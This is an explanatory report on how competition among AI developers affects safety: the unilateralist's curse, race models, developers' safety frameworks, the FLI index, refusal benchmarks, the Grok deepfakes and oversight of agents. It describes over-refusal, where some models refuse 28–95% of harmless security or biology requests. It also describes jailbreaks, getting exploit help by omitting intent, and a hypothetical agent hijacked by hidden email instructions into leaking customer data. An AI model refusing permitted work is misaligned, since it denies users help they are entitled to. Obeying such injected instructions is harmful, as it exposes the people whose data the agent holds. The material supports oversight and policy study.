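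Zhang doubts that this advantage will last. A defender must protect every weak point, while an attacker needs only one. AI tools still make mistakes, so operators of important systems hesitate to rely on them, whereas an attacker can try again. Zhang cites an early expert poll suggesting growing agreement that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Bengio and colleagues regard the balance as uncertain.

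Much of the evidence on defence shows that AI helps defenders, but not that publishing model weights does. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that finds unknown software flaws, reportedly helped to stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025, but Google could use it without releasing it to everyone. Anthropic likewise gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview without publishing its weights. Open weights are most useful to defenders whom these programmes leave out, such as small organisations and those in countries that the developer or its government doesn't trust.

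In software, there are many such defenders, and a model that finds a flaw can often help to repair it, so there is a serious case for openness. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, because only a few institutions can develop and distribute a vaccine, and the model's developer could give them access individually. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A developer could therefore reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws and withhold one that is equally good at designing viruses.

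## Why the least cautious developer can set the level of risk

A developer can withhold its own dangerous model, but if ten others can train something similar, any one of them can publish the weights, whatever the rest think. This can happen even if every developer means well, because one of them may misjudge the danger. Developers that understand the danger may also cut precautions to stay ahead of rivals. Researchers at Oxford have built a simple mathematical model of each problem.

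### One optimist is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want to act only if the step would do more good than harm. Each member has to estimate the net benefit, and some estimates are too high. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

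The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have released them there. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Like published weights, the rabbits could not be recalled once they had spread.

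The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a probability p of wrongly thinking the opposite. One developer judges correctly with probability 1 − p. If n developers judge independently, all of them are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

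The table uses p = 10%. Its last two columns drop the assumption of independence.

| Developers | All judge independently | Two camps, each judging as one | All judge alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 19% | 10% |

Each of the twenty developers judges as well as a single developer would, but if they judge independently, together they are almost nine times as likely to publish the harmful model. Real developers' judgements are partly alike because they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and run similar tests. This makes a harmful release less likely than that figure suggests, but it also means that when one developer is wrong, many others probably are too.

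The probability p falls as the step becomes more harmful, so the curse is strongest for steps that are only mildly harmful. In the paper's main example, the true value of the step is −1 and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and with four people the chance that someone acts is about 50%. If the true value is −2, each person's chance of error falls to about 2%, but with ten people there is still a 21% chance that someone acts.

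The calculation also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. A company that profits from a release has an incentive to judge it favorably. If that incentive raised p from 10% to 20%, the chance of a harmful release among ten independent developers would rise from 65% to 89%.

### How a group can avoid the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting. If a single developer has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing a harmful model, ten independent developers would each have to reduce their own chance to about 1% for the group to be no more likely to publish it.

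The paper describes three ways to follow the principle:

- **Sharing information and reasoning.** Developers could compare their evidence before deciding, which might settle the disagreement. This is difficult if the information is itself dangerous, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret.
- **Allowing for the curse.** A developer could ask what a release would be worth if every other developer had decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, a person acting alone should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. With two people the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it rises to 1.
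- **Deferring to the group.** A developer could obey a law or a vote even if it still disagrees, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

People who allow for the unilateralist's curse can avoid much of it without communicating with each other. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the common belief that the curse affects all agents, however they reason. But making this adjustment requires a good idea of how many others could act and how reliable their estimates are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could make it in practice.

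Voting is simpler and works very well if the voters' errors are independent. If each of ten developers has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful release, the chance that at least six do so is about 1 in 7,000. But if all ten judge alike, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is still 10%.

Scientists have sometimes managed to hold back as a group. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

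AI developers would find this harder because they are in different countries. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can shift the problem from developers to countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a risky step is the most likely to allow it. If the United States banned the publication of a certain kind of model, a Chinese developer could still publish one, and Americans could download it. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a country that wants to vote on a step but intends to take it whatever the result. Excluding that country from the vote might encourage others to accept the outcome, but would not stop it from going ahead.

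### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examine what happens when developers compete. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
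| μ | How much capability matters compared with cutting precautions |
| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

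Safety lowers the score because precautions take time and resources. For example, OpenAI's new system for monitoring its most capable models during training adds roughly 20% to the computing power required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to improve its model.

In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

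s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

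| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, more teams and more hostility both increase the risk. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to cut precautions, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival must cut precautions to stay ahead. If hostility is also at its maximum, the leader's safety level equals the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

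Extra teams can sometimes make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting precautions, only weak teams take large risks. The strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the strongest of two. For μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

When teams know only their own capability, the most capable team always wins and also takes the most precautions. The less cautious teams still increase the risk, because the most capable team would take more precautions if it didn't have to stay ahead of them.

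Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that each team treats a disaster as a total loss. A real company might bear only a small part of the harm it causes, which would give it even less reason to be careful.

Another simplification in the race model is that the race ends when the first team finishes. In the later model of training costs by Pilz and colleagues, others catch up with the winner, so a careful winner doesn't remove the danger from those who follow. But the winner's lead may give society time to prepare, a benefit that the race model leaves out.

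### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers take their rivals' conduct into account in their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the High threshold that the company applied to gpt-oss, allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High capability, or the more dangerous Critical level, "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

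- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) words the exception as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

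The exception relies on marginal risk, so it has the same weakness when many small changes add up. Requiring OpenAI to be more protective than its rival also does little if the rival is very careless. If the rival's safeguards stop 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the requirement by stopping 21%.

The condition on overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and the clause doesn't define a "meaningful" increase. An open-weight release could plausibly trigger the exception. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks in AISI's tests, so whether it triggers the exception would mainly depend on whether OpenAI considers its hacking capability High.

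The clause may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin reports that in August the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

Anthropic has also made some of its precautions depend on other developers. Its earlier policy included a promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this promise, and that an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, calls the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

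Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. This version of the policy took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

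Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It has instead made "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it aims to follow them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which allows weaker safeguards if a rival is careless, these commitments call for stronger safeguards if rivals are careful. This gives rivals a reason to improve, because Anthropic will then match their restraint. But a single relevant developer could prevent the stronger commitments from taking effect by refusing to follow the recommendations.

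These arrangements require developers to know about one another's safeguards. This is consistent with the race model, in which the danger comes from knowing about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce hostility. They suggest that teams could then agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone.

Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that, according to outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on AI risks, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. These changes are consistent with the race model but don't prove that competition caused them. A company might also change its policy because it has revised its view of the danger.

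### When caution pays

The race model leaves out rewards for caution. A bank may prefer an AI model that is hard to manipulate, and a company whose product causes damage may lose customers or face lawsuits. If such pressures halved the advantage of cutting precautions, the effect in the race model would be the same as doubling μ. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60% for five hostile teams that do not know any team's capability, including their own, and from 50% to zero for two such teams.

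Leading developers sometimes slow down voluntarily, so competition evidently doesn't force every developer to move as fast as it can. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning in August 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

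The race model allows for some of this, because a developer with a large enough lead can choose complete safety without losing the race. Pausing releases also sets a company back less than pausing training, since it can keep improving its models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said this hurt its competitive position. OpenAI now wants developers to adopt shared safety standards, partly because a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground.

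In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The race model supports this view to some extent, since teams choose their own safety levels and less hostile teams choose higher ones.

However, rewards for caution may have the least effect on the developers who most need them. Suppose there are ten independent developers, and rewards reduce the chance of publishing a harmful model from 10% to 1% for eight of them but don't affect the other two. The chance that at least one of the ten publishes a harmful model falls from 65% to 25%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the two unaffected developers, who alone would produce a 19% chance.

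Liability is especially weak for open-weight models. Investigators often can't tell which model a criminal used, so a victim may not know whom to sue. An anonymous person who uploads an altered model has no customers or reputation to lose. Incentives for caution are therefore likely to work better on large companies that sell access to closed models than on everyone who can publish weights.

### When the most cautious decide

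Requiring every developer to agree before any of them can publish would prevent the curse, but one mistaken developer could then block a beneficial release. If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a release harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues describe another form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can block an action. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what would be best for the world. A mistaken veto on publishing a model would deprive people of the benefits of open weights.

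A majority vote prevents the most optimistic or the most cautious developer from deciding for everyone, but people must still decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act excludes anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. A vote among developers of powerful models would therefore leave out people who chose not to build them, as well as the much larger number who would live with the consequences.

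Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, raised a related objection when it told Axios that there is also a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral has a commercial interest in openness, but developers of closed models share part of the concern. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power.

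A historical example also supports letting people act alone. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, objects that people often invoke the curse to stop others from doing things that might cause harm. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would probably have kept the documents secret.

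Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. A wider vote, including people without access to the documents, might also have supported Ellsberg. They accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when people deferred too much to authority. But scientists now win prizes for being original and publishing first, so they may be much less reluctant to act alone. AI developers also compete to release new models first, so they are unlikely to defer too much.

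## How safety practice differs between developers

The race model represents each developer's caution as a single number, s. In practice, caution takes several forms, and a developer may do well at one and neglect another.

For its release of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested for dangerous capabilities and had a threshold that required a response if reached. METR carried out an outside review, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considered the results before the launch.

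Security and incident reporting also matter throughout a model's life. Security keeps a thief or a disgruntled employee from spreading weights that the developer has chosen not to release. Incident reporting means telling regulators, other developers and the public when something goes wrong, so they can protect themselves and avoid the same mistake.

Testing and thresholds also achieve little unless someone has the authority to delay or stop a release when a test shows that the model is dangerous.

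### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous capability, by the company and by outsiders.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military work.
- **Safety frameworks:** published policies that set thresholds and responses.
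- **Existential safety:** plans for controlling AI that equals or surpasses humans.
- **Governance and accountability:** the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** what the company discloses about its models and incidents, and how it lobbies on regulation.

The institute's staff collected company documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best, and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

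The table shows the results alongside those of the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and adds three of the summer edition's domain grades.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
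| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

A developer's home country is only a weak guide to its safety practice. The four best companies are all American or American-owned, and no Chinese company scored above D-, but the three failing companies are American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and French (Mistral).

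Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in summer, but most of the changes are tiny. OpenAI lost its C+ because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the required 2.3. Two winter reviewers had left the panel and a new one had joined, which could easily shift an average by that much. The institute also added indicators for past incidents and military work.

xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, and these falls are harder to attribute to the new indicators. xAI already had an F for current harms in winter, so the new indicators in that domain can't have lowered its score. Its grades fell in four other domains: risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. For the first time since the first edition, it also didn't return the survey.

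### Gaps at the leading companies

Even the best companies have gaps in their testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model the reviewers graded. Such a trial measures how much a model helps with a dangerous task by comparing people who attempt it with the model and people who attempt it without. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss measured what the model could do alone, which is a less direct way to estimate how much it would help a novice.

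Outside evaluation is often not fully independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their external testers, and the reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its own safety tests. External testing can also finish late. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so outsiders could still influence the public release but not the first weeks of internal use.

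Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, but the other four companies had published none by June. The published frameworks rarely state thresholds as numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would oblige a company to act.

The reviewers also often could not find anyone with the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI's framework includes no designated decision-maker and no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic does better on this point, with a designated officer for its policy and outside reviews of its risk reports.

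If nobody inside a company can stop a release, employees may still be able to warn people outside. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and a policy doesn't guarantee that employees who speak out will be treated well. The reviewers scored Meta's written policy reasonably well but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

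### What the grades leave out

The grades depend heavily on disclosure. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing gets much the same grade as one that doesn't test. The institute has to assume that official reports are true, and it can't assess weight security because companies rarely reveal how well they protect their weights. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers don't know how much the reviewers disagreed.

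The institute also campaigns on the issue it is grading. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Axios notes that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

These indicators have little effect on the ranking. Both belong to the information sharing domain, and without that domain the top four companies stay in the same order and Mistral has an F in every other domain. The panel's views may have more effect on the overall level of the grades. A reviewer who thinks that nobody has a credible plan for controlling superintelligence will give low grades for existential safety, where the best grade was D+. The grades are therefore better evidence of how the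 companies compare than of whether the whole industry is close to failing.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, and that businesses using them can add whatever controls they need. The complaint is fair for one indicator, which measures whether a provider stops fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, because a developer that publishes weights can hardly do that. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework and test for dangerous capabilities, and Mistral got an F for both.

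The index doesn't cover Moonshot AI, which developed the leading open-weight model of late 2026. Testing models directly can fill some of these gaps, since it doesn't depend on what a company chooses to disclose.

### What the models refuse

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI gave the model 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but don't mention any malicious intent. An attacker could therefore get its help by leaving out the reason for the request.

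CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document for an AI assistant to carry out. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but an automated system that kept devising new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American models. Z.ai, the model's developer, had received an F for risk assessment a week earlier. The two results are compatible because a company can build a fairly robust assistant and publish almost nothing about how it assessed the risks. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI, but it describes its methods in detail and reported a result favourable to the Chinese model.

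The non-profit SaferAI found a starker contrast between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology capability, but it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could be used for good or harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. SaferAI isn't fully independent of the index, since it supplied the indicators for the safety frameworks domain, but its result is consistent with CAISI's results on ten exploit tasks.

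Some safeguards on closed models are also weak. The Next Web reports that testers at Far.ai, another non-profit, got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different harmful requests. Google DeepMind ranks third in the index and xAI seventh, so a developer can do well in the index and still have this weakness.

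### The cost of refusing too much

A high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety if the model also turns away people with good reasons to ask. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten models on 430 programs with known flaws. For each program, they asked the model for three things:

1. An analysis that finds and explains the flaw.
2. A proof of concept, which is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real.
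3. A working exploit.

The researchers counted every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept were harder to classify, because some only crash a program and others are nearly complete attacks. Three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning less work left for an attacker, and the researchers treated ratings of 3 and 4 as risky.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. The other two complied with some risky requests and were bad at telling dangerous proofs of concept from harmless ones. The three open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, rarely refused anything and produced working results for 62–68% of the safe requests and 59–64% of the risky ones.

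The closed models' developers have evidently chosen to lose many legitimate users rather than help an attacker. One such user was Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 in July 2026 after closed models refused to help it defend against an intrusion. Some errors are also unavoidable, because experts disagree about what is risky. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings, the two experts disagreed in more than one case in six about whether a proof of concept was risky.

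*RefusalBench* (2026) put the same biological research questions to a range of models, and refusal rates ran from 0.6% to 94.9%. The table uses Applied Scientific's published results for this benchmark. The last column is the share of clearly unacceptable requests that a model refused minus the share of harmless requests it refused. A model that always judged correctly would score 1, and one that refused everything or nothing would score 0.

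| Model | Weights | Harmless requests refused | All requests refused | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91% | 95% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 77% | 91% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 58% | 66% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 0% | 0% | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most questions, but it refused harmless ones almost as readily as dangerous ones. GPT-5.5 refused far fewer and distinguished much better between the two. The models from DeepSeek and Mistral, two of the companies that failed in the index, answered practically everything.

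Kimi K2.6 looks much less cautious in CAISI's safeguard tests. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than Kimi K2.6 and the other Chinese models did, though more often than American ones. The two tests asked different questions, which may explain why their results conflict. Another possible reason is that CAISI tested the Chinese models without added filters, as someone with a private copy would run them. A single refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about a developer unless the testers say what they asked and how they accessed the model.

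Moonshot AI's caution also varies by subject. When the British and American institutes tested its next model, Kimi K3, on hacking, the model helped with exploits and attacks "without pushback", according to Forkast.

### The Grok images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers its chatbot Grok on the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, anyone on X could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person by typing a short request. Users had it undress women and children and put them in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which comes from an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

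Users could make deepfakes with Grok without fine-tuning a model or finding a dark-web forum. xAI kept control of Grok and could have filtered requests, blocked edits to pictures of real people or withdrawn the image-editing feature at any time. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reports that Musk initially laughed off the trend.

It is only partly known how xAI decided to offer the feature without stronger limits. Gülen (2026), in *EU and UK eye investigations into X over Grok’s lack of safeguards*, writes that the European Commission ordered xAI to preserve documents after reports that Musk had blocked safety features. If those reports are accurate, the person with the most authority at xAI blocked precautions. This would matter because the company's framework names nobody else who could object.

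Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. X first warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. It then limited image creation to paying subscribers. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, criticised this step, which left the tool available to anyone who paid.

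Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X over sexualised imagery from Grok. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), one question is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. Assessing risk before such changes is the most basic practice the index covers. Even a brief assessment would probably have raised the possibility of someone uploading a picture of a child.

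On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X also began blocking users from generating such images in places where the images are illegal. Protection for the people pictured therefore depended partly on where the user was.

X made these changes nine days after Ofcom first contacted it. The developer of an open-weight image model couldn't have done this. xAI could have changed Grok before the scandal, but did so only after regulators intervened. Keeping a model closed therefore helps prevent harm only if the developer is willing to use its control over the model.

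The consequences for xAI have come more slowly. The European Commission also opened an investigation, and in December 2026 Vergnolle still described the investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing law. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited the images when they gave xAI an F for current harms, and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

### Weaker promises and new precautions

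Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks nevertheless rose from C+ in winter to B- in summer, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. The reviewers credited Anthropic for detailed definitions and outside checks, and Meta for its analysis of how people might misuse its models, so a policy can apparently become more thorough while committing the company to less.

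By the time the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three set much the same condition, that several well-funded developers in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. They didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

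Later in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, both without waiting for such an agreement. These pauses are better evidence of caution than an untested pledge. But a pledge tells outsiders in advance what should happen, so they can object if it doesn't, while a voluntary pause depends on what the company's leaders think at the time.

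Z.ai and Moonshot AI became more cautious over the same months. In July, Z.ai had no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer journalists' questions about it. In August, it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected partners tested the model, and in November it published a risk framework with Concordia AI. Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The index's evidence ends in June, so Z.ai's D- doesn't account for these changes.

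Commercial pressure may be part of the reason. CAISI notes that Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and that its market value had risen roughly tenfold by July, to $65 billion. A listed company of that size has more to lose from a scandal than a small laboratory, and more reason to reassure foreign customers and regulators.

The new precautions have so far changed how these companies release models more than how the models respond to requests. GLM-5.3 had a staged release but still rarely refused risky requests when Saebo and colleagues tested it. Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted every attack that AISI gave it.

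## What goes wrong when systems run without oversight

Z.ai and Moonshot AI took more care over their releases in 2026, but neither can supervise copies of its models that other companies run. Tse and colleagues write that open-weight models shift the burden of managing risk "downstream to users and communities". Any company that builds on a model has to supervise its own product. If it runs its own copy of the model, it must also do the monitoring and repairs that a closed model's developer would handle, or go without them. The developer's safety grade is therefore a poor guide to how safely other companies run its models.

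### A shop's refund agent

Suppose a furniture shop with 50 employees receives 400 customer emails a day. The shop downloads an open-weight model and connects it to the company's mailbox, order records and payment system. This creates an agent, a system in which a model takes actions such as sending messages or moving money. The agent reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. It does well in a week of trials, and the shop leaves it running.

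To save time, the shop gives the agent the manager's login, which can pay refunds but can also export the whole customer list. An email arrives with hidden instructions to send that list to an outside address. CAISI tried this kind of hijacking on GLM-5.2. If the agent follows the instructions, it exposes the details of every customer. Tight permissions limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack. An agent that could open only one order at a time might make the same mistake, but it would expose only one customer.

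The shop also keeps no log of what the agent read and did. After the leak, the shop can't find out which message caused it or whether the agent had obeyed similar messages before, so it can't be sure the danger is over.

A log helps only if somebody checks it. Suppose a supplier changes its product codes, and the agent starts wrongly refunding $60 on one email in 100. That costs the shop $240 a day. If the shop notices only when it prepares its quarterly accounts, after 90 days, it will have lost $21,600. Customers seldom complain about being overpaid, so the shop can't rely on them to report the fault. Checking every reply would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but an employee who reads 40 randomly chosen cases a day has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of these errors within five days.

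Meanwhile, the model's developer publishes a new version that resists a recently discovered hijacking trick. Nobody at the shop follows such announcements. Even if someone did, the shop would have to fine-tune the new version on its own emails, as it did the old one, and repeat its trials before switching. It keeps using the old version, although the trick is now public.

Suppose a shop's AI agent starts emailing every customer the same apology and voucher, over and over, on a Saturday. An employee notices and closes the shop's chat window, but the program that sends the emails runs elsewhere, and the contractor who set it up is on holiday. To stop the agent quickly, the shop needs someone with the authority and means to do it, and it should have tested the procedure beforehand. The shop also needs a way to handle refunds by hand, or the manager will hesitate to switch the agent off on a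 busy day.

How much of this work is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do. If the shop used the same model only to answer questions about opening hours, and gave it no access to orders or payments, the shop could safely do much less of this work.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

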